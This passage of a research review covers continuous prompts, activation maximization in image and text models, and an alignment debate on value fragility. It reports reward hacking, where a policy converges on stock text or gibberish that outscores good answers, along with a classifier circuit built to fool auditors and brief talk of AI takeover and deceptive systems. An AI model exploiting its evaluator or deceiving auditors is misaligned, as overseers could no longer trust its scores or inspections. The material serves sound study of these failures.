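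This also weakens one of the earlier results. When Lester and colleagues started their vectors at the names of the task's labels, those names were often still among the nearest words after training. This may only mean that the vectors never left the regions around those names. However, the label names also appeared near prompts that started from random values, which the starting point can't explain.

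Khashabi and colleagues also warn of a security risk. A company could sell a prompt for ranking job applications that reads as a fair description of the task but discriminates against a minority.

### Can a written instruction do the same job?

Even if the words nearest to the vectors are useless, some other text might have the same effect as the vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested a few such texts. Their "teacher" was a version of gpt-oss trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and their "student" was the same model before that training. They trained a prompt of 256 vectors to make the student give the teacher's correct answers.

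They then had the models read the same solutions to 100 new problems and compared their predictions for each next token. If D is the average KL divergence from the teacher's predictions, the share of the gap that a prompt closes is

1 − D(student with prompt) / D(student alone).

The continuous prompt reduced D from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8 percent of the gap. It made the student more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". With the prompt, the student tended to check its intermediate results instead of moving on.

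An instruction to question and check every intermediate result closed 2.1 percent of the gap, a longer version closed 1.6 percent, and a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1 percent. Setting the model to high reasoning effort closed none of it. The random tokens the continuous prompt started from closed 2 percent, about as much as the best instruction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt hasn't learned a message that can be put into words. I would conclude only that the instructions they tried don't reproduce it. The comparison is uneven because the vectors were trained on thousands of the teacher's answers, while the researchers wrote the instructions without such feedback. An optimized token string or a few of the teacher's solutions would have been a stronger baseline. The measure also depends on matching the teacher's exact words, so a student that checked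 its work just as carefully, but wrote "Let me verify" where the teacher writes "But", would get little credit. The researchers didn't report how many problems the student solved with each instruction, and they studied only one continuous prompt.

They also tested where the prompt has its effect by hiding it from parts of the text. The prompt kept 80 percent of its benefit when only the answer's tokens could draw on it, and 33 percent when only the question's tokens could. So it influences how the model writes the answer more than how it processes the question. An instruction can in principle act the same way, since the answer's tokens can draw on it too.

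### Why rounding loses the score

In the same experiment, the trained vectors for gpt-oss had barely changed direction, so rounding each one to the token closest in direction would return practically all of them to their starting tokens. The starting tokens closed 2 percent of the gap, compared with 86.8 percent for the trained vectors. Nearly all of the improvement came from small movements within the tokens' regions, which rounding erases.

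Rounding can also fail when a vector has moved into another token's region. Training found a good score at the vector's position but never tested the token that the vector rounds to. That token may be a poor choice even among the available ones, as in the sketch. In a prompt of 256 vectors, rounding also changes all the vectors at once, even though training adjusted them to work together.

Patel and colleagues likewise report that replacing a continuous prompt with its nearest tokens loses the prompt's entire gain. They also tried PEZ, a search method that Skapars and colleagues tested too. At every step, PEZ rounds the prompt to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded vectors. With a small T5 model answering yes-or-no questions, the best continuous prompt reached 62 percent accuracy, while PEZ reached 38 percent, the same as no prompt.

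These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. They add up to 100 percent, as they would if the model always answered "yes" with the continuous prompt and always answered "no" otherwise. The continuous prompt may therefore contain no information about the questions. Patel and colleagues attribute the PEZ result to a search that failed to converge.

### Having the model describe the prompt

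Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, use the model itself to translate a continuous prompt into text. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the model on the continuous prompt and saves the activations at one layer. It then runs the model on a second text, which lists descriptions of several other tasks and ends with a row of placeholders. InSPEcT replaces the activations at the placeholders with the saved ones, and the model continues the list with a new description.

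Llama 2 described a sentiment prompt as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". It described a news-sorting prompt as "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which names all four labels. The best descriptions had a word-overlap score of 0.8 to 0.9 with a reference description, where 1 is a perfect match. Descriptions generally became more accurate as the prompts performed better, and longer prompts gave better descriptions than short ones.

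This is much better than a list of nearest words because it draws on what the model computes from the whole prompt. But the second text tells the model to expect a classification task, which narrows the possible answers. Descriptions of poorly trained prompts were often unclear, and Ramati and colleagues left out a fifth task on which both accuracy and descriptions were poor. Giving the model a description as an instruction also doesn't necessarily produce the same labels as the original prompt.

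InSPEcT can also expose shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on natural language inference, where certain words are known to go with certain labels, and asked the model which features the prompts used. When the answer mentioned one of these words, the model tended to overuse the associated label on examples containing that word. When the answer didn't mention the word, there was no such bias on average. This is useful evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model does, since a description can sound plausible without being accurate.

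### Training for readability, and new words

Another approach is to ask for readable text during training. Patel and colleagues tried this with RLPrompt, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, by adding a reward for low perplexity. RLPrompt produces ordinary tokens, so this experiment avoids rounding but doesn't make continuous prompts readable. These are their results for film reviews with five-token prompts:

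| Training goal | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Low perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The second prompt is 10 points less accurate than the first and hardly easier to understand. With 15 tokens, optimizing the combined goal produced "Site" three times, "Manager" many times and then "State" three times. The search exploited the stand-in for readability through this repetition, as other searches exploit reward models.

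Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that existing words are always enough for understanding AI. They propose adding new words to the model's vocabulary and training only their embeddings. Each new word is a continuous prompt of one vector, but people can use it in ordinary sentences and combine it with other words. They trained one word that controls the length of answers, another that makes repeated answers more varied, and a third for what the model itself treats as a good answer. Using a new word instead of "good" reminds people that the model's concept may differ from their own.

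A model can sometimes explain such a word. In an informal experiment, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trained a word that made Google's Gemma 3 4B answer in a single sentence when asked to "give me a ___ answer". Asked for synonyms, Gemma listed "absence", "no" and "lack". Using "lack" in place of the new word also affected the model's answers, although few people would ask for a "lack answer" if they wanted a short one. The paper calls "lack" a machine-only synonym. Unlike in the failures above, this trained vector led to an ordinary word with a related effect. The researchers found "lack" by asking the model, not by looking for nearby words in embedding space.

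### Hidden abilities or new parameters?

If a continuous prompt makes a model much better at mathematics, the model may already have had the ability, or training the prompt may have put it into the vectors. Which is true matters to anyone who uses such prompts to test what a model could do.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, treats soft prompts as a way to reveal abilities, and measures how accessible an ability is by the smallest number of vectors that brings the error below a chosen threshold. Repeating a short string is easy by this measure. For a five-token string, one vector cut the error of a small Pythia model from 17.3 to 2.24, and 64 vectors cut it to 0.02. But no prompt improved the same model's predictions of ordinary text from the Pile, where the error was 2.64 without a prompt and 2.66 with 64 vectors. This makes sense if prompts mainly select among abilities the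 model already has, because its original training had already optimized it to predict ordinary text.

Bailey and colleagues suggested in 2023 that continuous prompts can be seen as adversarial exploits. Nordby accepts this description but replies that the test is meant to use every available exploit. He prefers prompts to methods such as LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the weights, because altering the model's internal operation could introduce new abilities.

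A continuous prompt can improve a model about as much as a LoRA of similar size. Zhang and colleagues trained a prompt of 737,280 numbers and a LoRA of 814,080 for gpt-oss on the same 28,946 answers. The prompt recovered 96.1 percent of the teacher's gain in mathematics, and the LoRA 95.7 percent. A continuous prompt can also hold far more information than a written one. A string of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000 carries at most about 4,500 bits, while 737,280 numbers of 32 bits each take up 23.6 million bits. Training surely uses only part of that capacity.

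Short prompts are better evidence of an existing ability. In a separate series of runs, Zhang and colleagues found that two vectors recovered 51 percent of the teacher's gain, eight recovered 74 percent and 32 recovered 90 percent. The two vectors probably trigger habits such as checking, which the model already had but seldom used. They consist of 5,760 numbers, which seem too few to contain half of what reinforcement learning taught the model about mathematics. The percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test problems to pick the best stage of each training run.

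Results on unfamiliar material also support this. Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on textbooks. It scored 66.8 with a continuous prompt and 54.3 with all its weights retrained, probably because the prompt had less capacity to fit the peculiarities of the training questions. On the other five test collections, the two methods scored within 2 points of each other.

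One useful control would be to train the same prompt on a network that can't have the ability. When Kervadec and colleagues did this with token prompts on untrained copies of a language model, accuracy was almost always zero. A continuous prompt might score higher on an untrained network, and that score would indicate how much the vectors can supply by themselves.

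## How do the extremes of text models compare with those of image models?

The best-known results of activation maximization are pictures of recognizable things, such as fur, balls or animal faces, whereas optimized text is often gibberish. Researchers got those pictures by restricting the search or by training the network differently. An unrestricted search on an ordinary image network usually produces static, so the contrast doesn't show that image networks learned their concepts better than text models did.

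### Early pictures and fooling images

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximization its name. They started from random pixels and moved the image along the gradient until the activation of the chosen neuron stopped rising. Multiplying all the pixel values by a constant can raise an activation without changing the pattern, so they rescaled the image after every step. In symbols, they looked for

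x* = argmax h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h is the neuron's activation, ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector, and ρ is the average length of the images in the dataset.

Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random images for each neuron, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern with similar activations. Thompson and colleagues' runs on the "example" neuron, by contrast, ended at very different activations. Text may have more local peaks, but the difference could also arise because Erhan and colleagues used far smaller networks, trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs.

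Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs, would assign to one of 1,000 categories with high confidence. They tried three searches:

| Search | Confidence | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to single pixels | Median of 22%, but at least 99% for 45 categories | Static |
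| Random changes to a program that draws regular patterns | Median of 88%, similar to real photographs | Abstract patterns |
| Gradient ascent on the pixels | 99.99% | Mostly unrecognizable |

The abstract patterns often contained a clue to the category, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". People would not have guessed the category from the image, but they could often see the connection once they knew it. Many patterns repeated one element, and removing some copies often lowered the model's confidence slightly. Text searches also produce repetition. Thompson and colleagues banned the word "dog" from their search for texts that predict it because the search otherwise often repeated the word.

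Some of these images also worked on other networks. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64 percent of the pattern images. The figure was 17 to 21 percent for networks with different designs, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance. The search must therefore find some patterns that many networks associate with a category, along with quirks of a single network.

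Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers fail because they estimate the probability of a label given an image, but not the probability of the image itself. A classifier has to divide all possible images among its categories, so the region it assigns to "baseball" is far larger than the region that photographs of baseballs occupy. Sentiment classifiers have the same problem with fragments of text.

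### Restricting the search

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got noise from unrestricted searches. They suspect that the network's design is part of the cause, because layers that shrink the image leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They group the remedies into three families.

The simplest restriction is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels or to blur the image at every step. For example, a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has one, so the second row gets a smaller penalty. But this also discourages real edges. Another restriction is to shift, rotate and resize the image slightly before each step, so that the search can't rely on noise that works only in one exact position. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The strongest restriction is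 to search only among images that a trained image generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had already introduced several restrictions that made the pictures clearer.

Olah and colleagues also changed the search so that it adjusts the strength of coarse and fine patterns across the whole image, instead of adjusting each pixel separately. This leaves the maxima where they were but affects which one the search reaches. The pictures looked much better and developed faster, although the researchers say that a fair comparison is difficult. The search method therefore accounts for some of the difference between static and a recognizable picture, even when the network and the score stay the same.

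A clear optimized image can still give the wrong idea of what a neuron responds to. The image for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. When the program also rewarded differences between several images, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and color.

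### Training the network differently

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, left the search unrestricted and changed the network's training. In adversarial training, a program finds the small change δ to each training image that increases the classifier's error the most, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. The training minimizes the average of

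max loss(x + δ, correct label), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε limits the size of the change.

Plain gradient searches gave different results on two networks of the same design, one with adversarial training and one without. For the ordinary network, the results often looked meaningless or still resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, each neuron gave the same recognizable pattern whatever the starting image, and that pattern also appeared in the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly. The evidence on recognizability is a set of example pictures, but the comparison is a good one because the search and the network design were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from training.

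A second experiment shows that adversarial training changes more than the network's resistance to tiny edits. In the ordinary network, Engstrom and colleagues could give one image nearly the same internal vector as a completely different image while hardly changing how it looked. In the adversarially trained network, they had to change the image by much more than ε, the limit used in training.

Researchers have retrained text models on triggers and on bad answers that reward models scored highly, but no one seems to have tested whether the strongest inputs became more readable. An image experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that such retraining can have a narrower effect. They added a category for fooling images to AlexNet's training data, and the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88 to 12 percent. But the network had learned to detect the style of the drawing program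 that made the fooling images, so it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had made with the same kind of program into this category. With a network for handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help.

### Do the pictures help people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimized pictures help people predict what a network responds to. Participants saw reference images for one feature of an image network and had to choose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either optimized pictures, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs:

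| Reference images | Optimized | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Several, for both high and low activation | 82% correct | 92% correct |
| One, for high activation only | 65% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the optimized pictures helped, but photographs helped more. Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than other people. The test somewhat favors photographs because participants had to make predictions about photographs. Optimized pictures might be a better guide to unusual inputs, which the test did not include.

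No one seems to have run a similar prediction test with optimized text. Cardoso and colleagues' raters already knew which pattern to look for, so their ratings can't be compared with these percentages.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, list this experiment and later ones by Zimmermann and colleagues among studies in which people often struggled to make sense of optimized pictures. They also question whether the pictures explain how a network processes photographs. They optimized a picture for each category of an image classifier and compared its activations with those of real photographs, on a scale where two photographs of the same category score 1 and two of different categories score 0. In the first two thirds of the network's layers, the optimized pictures scored close to 0, so the activations for an optimized "cat" were about as similar to those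 for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized pictures don't explain how the network processes photographs. A picture can still show what raises the final score. They also tested only one visualization method, on the last layer of one network. Kervadec and colleagues found a similar difference between optimized prompts and prompts written by people.

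This difference also lets someone deceive an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues built a small circuit into a classifier that recognized optimized images with 99.5 percent accuracy and switched between two neurons accordingly. The resulting unit could respond to feathers in photographs, while a search for its strongest input produced a donut. Manipulating every unit in the last layer this way lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A similar method might work in a language model, because Kervadec and colleagues' simple classifier could also tell optimized prompts from human ones. Fluent optimized text would probably be harder to detect.

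Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's highest and lowest activations, even knowing which inputs produce them. If you guess the midpoint for every other input, you will never be wrong by more than half the range, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The same reasoning applies to strings, so you can infer little about the other scores from the highest one. But this is a worst case, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance, so the maximum is informative in at least some trained networks.

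### Tiny changes and whole tokens

An image of 256 × 256 pixels with three color values per pixel contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose that moving one of them across its full range changes a classifier's logit by 0.01 on average. If a program moves every number by 1/255 of its range in the direction that helps, the logit rises by

196,608 × 0.01 / 255 = 7.7.

This is enough to raise a probability from 50 to 99.95 percent without a noticeable change in the image. Real networks aren't this simple, but Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Goodfellow and colleagues that attributes large regions of misplaced confidence to the combination of nearly linear behavior and many dimensions.

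A search over ten tokens can't spread its effect as thinly as a search over an image's pixels. It can make only ten substitutions, and a reader can see every one. The search that produced 2,048 tokens of gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers had many more tokens to change, but those changes were visible too.

The experiment on free vectors in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* suggests that tokens being discrete isn't why text searches produce gibberish. It used plain, unrestricted gradient ascent, as in the image searches that produce static, and the results were even further from language than a string of random words. The vectors lay in a different part of the embedding space from real words. They were only 1.29 times as long as the word vectors, so their length doesn't explain why they activated the neurons so much more strongly. Having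 to use real tokens makes the search harder, but it also keeps the result closer to language.

### Smoothness and fluency

A smoothness penalty compares neighboring pixels, while a fluency penalty uses a language model that takes all the preceding text into account. The fluency penalty is therefore more like an image generator. Thompson and colleagues found that measuring fluency with a larger language model gave texts that were easier to understand, but the added clarity might come from the language model instead of the feature under study. Image generators have the same drawback. Song and colleagues' search for natural triggers is an even closer match, because it adjusted a text generator's input the way image searches adjust an image generator's input.

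Blurring has no equivalent for tokens, since there is no token halfway between "cat" and "pizza". The closest equivalent to shifting and rotating an image is probably testing a trigger in front of many reviews, which also rules out strings that work in only one setting. Even with this testing, the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" does not read as criticism.

Restricting the search makes a larger difference to what people can recognize in images than in text. Restrictions can change an image from static to an animal's face, but a fluency penalty on text made little difference to what Cardoso and colleagues' raters could recognize. An image search has to build every recognizable part from pixels, whereas a text search can use words that are already recognizable, such as "magnet".

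### Recognizable pictures and readable sentences

People also judge optimized text more strictly than optimized pictures. They call a picture recognizable if they can see fur in it, even if the fur has strange colors and covers the whole image, but they call a text gibberish if its grammar is broken, even when its topic is obvious. Poerner and colleagues' string "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" is clearly mostly about food, so it would pass the test for pictures. Most optimized pictures would fail a test as strict as the one for text, because nobody would mistake them for photographs.

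Human perception may also account for part of the gap. We can recognize an eye or an ear when it is in the wrong place, but a sentence often loses its meaning when its words are out of order. No experiment seems to have measured both effects on the same scale.

The closest matches between text and images are these:

| Text | Closest image result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated keywords for a sentiment classifier | Repeated patterns for an image classifier | The keywords are easier to recognize |
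| Strings for neurons and SAE latents | Restricted searches on neurons | Text often has a recognizable part without a fluency penalty |
| Gibberish for reward models | Static that a classifier labels with over 99% confidence | A reward has no upper limit, so gibberish can beat a good answer by a wide margin |
| Free vectors in BERT | Unrestricted gradient ascent on pixels | People can look at an image but not at a vector |

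These matches are only approximate because the networks, searches and targets all differ. A controlled comparison could use one model that accepts both images and text. Researchers would choose a single output, such as the word "dog", search for the image and the text that raise it most, and ask people what each result shows. They could also optimize free vectors instead of text, so both searches could use gradient ascent. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

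## Does an unnatural maximum show that the concept was learned badly?

A model that gives its highest score to nonsense may still have learned the concept well. The maximum depends on the model's largest mistakes, which can be so rare that they don't affect how it ranks ordinary text. To find out what went wrong, researchers need other tests, such as checking whether the same string also scores highly on other models and whether retraining removes the weakness.

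### Four explanations

The model may have learned only surface cues, such as words and phrases that usually accompany the concept. A classifier that adds up word weights is the extreme case, though it may still classify most ordinary reviews correctly.

Alternatively, the model may have learned the concept from its training texts, but those texts don't define a score for text unlike them. The model may then score such text arbitrarily, as sentiment classifiers do with fragments of reviews.

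The fault could also lie in the readout, the last step of the calculation. A reward model typically multiplies each entry of the network's final vector by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one entry measures the quality of an answer and another stays near zero for all ordinary text. Training hardly affects the second entry's weight, so it might end up at 0.5 by chance, while the first entry's weight is 1. A good answer with entries of 8 and 0.1 scores 8.05. A gibberish string with entries of 1 and 60 scores 31, even though its quality entry is correctly low.

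Finally, the search may have found a rare error, an isolated mistake by a good scorer among an astronomical number of strings.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Does the string fool other models? | Effect of retraining | Accuracy on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Often, if they learned from similar data | Helps if the new examples separate the cues from the concept | High, except where the cues are misleading |
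| Undefined score | Sometimes, if the models extrapolate in similar ways | Marking some gibberish as bad also lowers the score of similar gibberish | High, even where cues are misleading |
| Faulty readout | Rarely, if they have different final weights | Retraining only the final weights is enough | High, even where cues are misleading |
| Rare error | Almost never | Fixes that string and leaves the others | High, even where cues are misleading |

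More than one of these can be true of the same model. It is also hard to tell an undefined score from a faulty readout by looking only at the score. Researchers can try to separate the two by keeping the network's final vectors and training new weights on them with a few examples of gibberish. If the new score handles other kinds of gibberish correctly, the vectors already contained the information needed to do so.

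Surface cues explain the sentiment triggers fairly well, since many of the triggers also worked on other networks. They are less likely to explain the gibberish that reward models score highly, because words like "Enumeration" aren't typical of good children's stories. Zhang and colleagues scored each set of strings only with the reward model they had optimized it for, so we can't tell from their results whether other reward models make the same mistakes.

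The unreadable prompts that Duan and colleagues found also work on other models, but the search started from the original words and kept strings that preserved the meaning for two models at once. This transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether gibberish that one reward model scores highly would also score highly on another.

### A good scorer with a nonsensical maximum

An invented case illustrates the rare-error explanation. Suppose people would rate ordinary texts from 0 to 10, with the ratings spread evenly, and a scorer is always 1 point too high or 1 point too low on these texts, with equal probability. But one string in a billion is gibberish that deserves a 0, and the scorer gives it 30.

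This scorer ranks ordinary texts well, getting 91 percent of pairs right. It can reverse two texts only if their true ratings are less than 2 points apart. That is true of 36 percent of pairs, and the scorer reverses a quarter of those. A benchmark of 10,000 pairs drawn at random from all strings would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including any of the bad strings, and a benchmark of ordinary text would include none.

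Yet ordinary text can score at most 11, so all the bad strings score higher. About 10⁴² of the 10⁵¹ possible ten-token strings are bad.

Without the rare errors, the highest-scoring text would be good. If a scorer is never off by more than ε on any string, the string it scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Here ε would be 1, so a text that deserves a 10 would score at least 9. The highest-scoring text would then also score at least 9 and deserve at least an 8. High benchmark accuracy doesn't provide this guarantee, because it reflects typical errors and the guarantee depends on the largest error on any string.

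How much the bad strings matter depends on how many candidates a program scores. If it draws them at random from all strings, these are the chances that it will find a bad one:

| Strings scored | Chance of finding at least one bad string |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% |

The same scorer could therefore be safe for choosing among a hundred answers and useless for an unrestricted search.

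Retraining the scorer on one bad string would leave about 10⁴² others. Using several scorers and taking the lowest score would help more if their errors were independent. Two scorers would then both overrate one string in 10¹⁸, which still leaves 10³³ ten-token strings. With six scorers, the expected number falls to about 0.001. But reward models often share a base model or preference data, so their errors are probably not independent, and six scorers that all make the same mistake are no better than one.

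This toy case proves only that a model can learn a concept well and still have a nonsensical maximum. A model can also have a readable maximum without having learned the concept well. For example, a word-weight classifier might have "captivating captivating captivating" as its maximum and still misread every review that says "not captivating".

### Are the errors isolated?

The results of Zhang and colleagues are hard to explain by isolated errors. One pass over their 10,000 training prompts, with 8 responses each, produces 80,000 scored strings. Even a hundred passes would produce only 8 million, which gives less than a 1 percent chance of finding a one-in-a-billion string by luck.

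Their search could instead follow gradual improvements in the score. With the second mapping on the Llama-based reward model, only 9 of 800 responses beat GPT-5's answers before training, possibly because GPT-5's own answers to those prompts scored badly. The average score then rose during training until all 800 responses won. Across prompts, the lowest-scoring of the eight responses averaged 42.8 and the highest 44.5, so the trained model had found many high-scoring strings rather than an occasional lucky one.

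High-scoring gibberish may still be a tiny fraction of all strings, but the scores around it evidently rise in a way that training can follow. This pattern fits an undefined score or a faulty readout better than it fits isolated errors. It also suggests that retraining might help, since correcting a few strings in a family may correct the rest.

### The argument that value is fragile

People who worry about advanced AI have long debated whether a system with a slightly wrong idea of what is good would be disastrous. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that human values have many parts, and that losing any one of several could make the future worthless. For example, a system with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another system might value the feeling of discovery but not care whether anyone discovers anything.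 A third might make real discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines the claim more generally as the view that slightly different value systems tend to produce importantly different results under extreme optimization.

Whether they do depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose, in an invented example, that a system divides 10 units of effort between enjoyment (a) and variety (b), and that the true value is a × b:

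| What the system maximizes | Its choice | True value |
|---|---|---|
| a × b (correct) | 5 and 5 | 25 |
| a^0.6 × b^0.4 (wrong weights) | 6 and 4 | 24 |
| a (variety left out) | 10 and 0 | 0 |

Getting the weights wrong reduces the value by 4 percent, while leaving out variety reduces it to zero. If the true value were a + b instead, every choice would be equally good. Yudkowsky's examples all leave out a value entirely, and they depend on the missing part being essential. He doesn't claim that every omission would be fatal.

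Yudkowsky rejects the objection that a highly intelligent system would notice its mistake, because the system would judge any change to its values by the ones it already has. A system that maximizes the number of paperclips would have no reason to start valuing anything else. An intelligent system also wouldn't have to dislike repetition. Most systems that maximize a score would explore only as long as exploring helped raise it, then repeat the best option they had found.

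Some people would welcome a future shaped by beings very different from us, and he says he would too. But wanting a strange and wonderful future is itself a human value, so that value also has to survive in whatever shapes the future.

### Learned values and written ones

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, doubts the argument because it relies on a few examples in which someone writes down a list of values and forgets an item. She expects values that a network learns from data to be much closer to human ones, though not exactly right. In terms of the table above, a network would be more likely to get the weights slightly wrong than to leave out variety. The Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* also discusses whether deep learning systems are already fairly good at understanding what people intend.

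Grace also points out that the argument assumes an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its values forever. If people can keep correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the systems gain influence. Critics reply that this may be humanity's last good chance to get the values right, and that a system that deceives its developers could have goals far from the intended ones, because training would no longer correct them.

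John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that "close" has no fixed meaning. Two things that seem similar to people may be far apart in a network's representation, and vice versa. He suggests looking at how quickly value falls in each direction away from the best outcome. Near that outcome, the loss from an error of size d is about ½λd², where λ measures how much the direction matters. If λ is 0.02 in one direction and 2 in another (invented values), an error of size 3 causes a loss of 0.09 in the first direction and 9 in the second.

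Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replies that networks are good at learning which differences matter. Handwritten rules for recognizing images or speech would also be fragile, but networks do both well. He thinks that networks misread some images because their training data is too limited, and that richer data, including touch and interaction, would give them concepts closer to ours. Wentworth answers that predicting images well isn't the same as sharing human concepts, and that nobody has a reliable way to check whether a network shares them. He compares this to building the world's largest bridge on the evidence that smaller ones have stood. Shah replies that he is predicting what will happen, not claiming that anyone can guarantee it.

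In the same discussion, someone proposed a test much like the searches in the earlier sections. Researchers would find the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and check whether people see a cat. If they do, then by analogy an AI's idea of a perfect world might also be good.

An unrestricted search on an ordinary image network usually produces static, but adversarially trained networks give recognizable patterns, so the outcome depends partly on training. Reward models also have unnatural high-scoring inputs, such as the gibberish that outscores GPT-5's answers.

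These results are evidence against the idea that a learned scorer will be only slightly wrong everywhere. But they don't show that networks leave out parts of a concept, as in Yudkowsky's examples. Both reward models usually gave random gibberish very low scores, so they had learned to penalize incoherence in most cases but failed to do so in a few. A scorer can therefore have a worthless maximum without omitting part of the concept, and a longer list of values wouldn't prevent that.

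Grace's best reply to the text evidence is that these searches attack a scorer that nobody is correcting. Retraining on bad examples has worked against some searches, but nobody has shown that it removes every such error.

### Does an agent have to look for its own errors?

Alex Turner, who also works on AI alignment, accepts that no evaluator can withstand an unrestricted search, but he thinks developers can avoid building agents that search that way. In 2022 he illustrated this with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. As he gets smarter, he discovers flaws in her judgment and learns that some bizarre plan would get a far higher rating than studying. The other child wants to work hard. He makes plans and compares them, but he has no reason to look for one that would fool him, because being fooled wouldn't get any work done.

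Turner sees values as guiding an agent's search for plans, not as what the agent tries to maximize. Someone who likes sweets doesn't look for whatever pattern would most excite the part of the brain that responds to sweets. An agent that considers a few plans at a time also faces much less risk than one that considers every possible plan. If such an agent used the scorer in the toy case to compare five random plans for each of a million decisions, it would have a 0.5 percent chance of encountering any of the bad strings.

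Turner admits that such an agent can still make serious mistakes. A commenter suggested that the hardworking child might read about brain surgery and ask a friend to operate on him to improve his concentration. Turner agrees that this could happen, but says the child isn't trying to find such mistakes.

Shah mainly objects that developers still have to give the agent the right values. If they want it to make diamonds but accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, it may skillfully pursue pictures without ever trying to fool an evaluator. Turner answers that values can be imperfect and still good enough. A person who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white diamonds will both make diamonds. Shah agrees that small differences like this are harmless, but worries about larger ones that developers fail to notice.

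Turner also argues that rewarding an agent correctly during training is much easier than evaluating every possible plan, because the rewards only have to be right in situations that actually occur. In a training run of a million responses, this means judging a million strings correctly instead of 10⁵¹. That is still demanding. For example, the language model that learned to write only "Solution" had produced that answer during training, and the judge had accepted it.

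### What the text experiments can test

An experiment on text can show that the maximum of a learned score is worthless. The reward-model experiments come close to showing this, because they found gibberish that scored far above good answers, though they didn't find the true maximum. This supports one step of Yudkowsky's argument, but it doesn't test whether human values combine like a product or a sum, or how much power an AI would have to act on a mistaken score.

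Text experiments bear more directly on Grace's view because they measure how well networks learn complicated concepts from human judgments. So far, the results suggest that networks learn these concepts well enough to rank most ordinary text, but not well enough to withstand a determined search. The experiments can't show whether people will correct AI systems quickly enough.

These results support Turner's premise that a strong search will exploit an evaluator, but they hardly test his proposed solution. Programs like GCG and TOMPA search only for a high score, so they resemble the child who only cares about his mother's ratings. We can't infer from their exploiting the scorer how an agent with other goals would behave.

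An agent's behavior also depends on more than which input scores highest. A classifier scores the text it receives but doesn't choose it. A language model trained against a reward model generates text from its own probabilities, and the reward model often isn't used after training. Strings that the language model never produced during training can't have affected it directly, even if the reward model would score them highly.

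Training can still find a reward model's errors even if the language model doesn't search for them. The language model that always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" didn't have to understand the reward model or plan to exploit it. Training made high-scoring responses more common until the model gave that one every time. Turner's argument is about how an agent plans, so it doesn't apply to errors that training finds in this way.

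The risk also depends on how a system uses the scorer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a model that helps oversee another model is more likely to be exploited if its output is the training signal. The risk is lower if the training goal is largely independent of that output, as with a tool that only inspects the finished model. Choosing the best of a few samples carries an intermediate risk.

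Researchers could test Turner's claim more directly by giving a capable agent an ordinary writing task and access to the reward model that will grade its work. They could first confirm that the agent can find high-scoring gibberish when asked for it, then see whether it submits gibberish when asked only for a good story.
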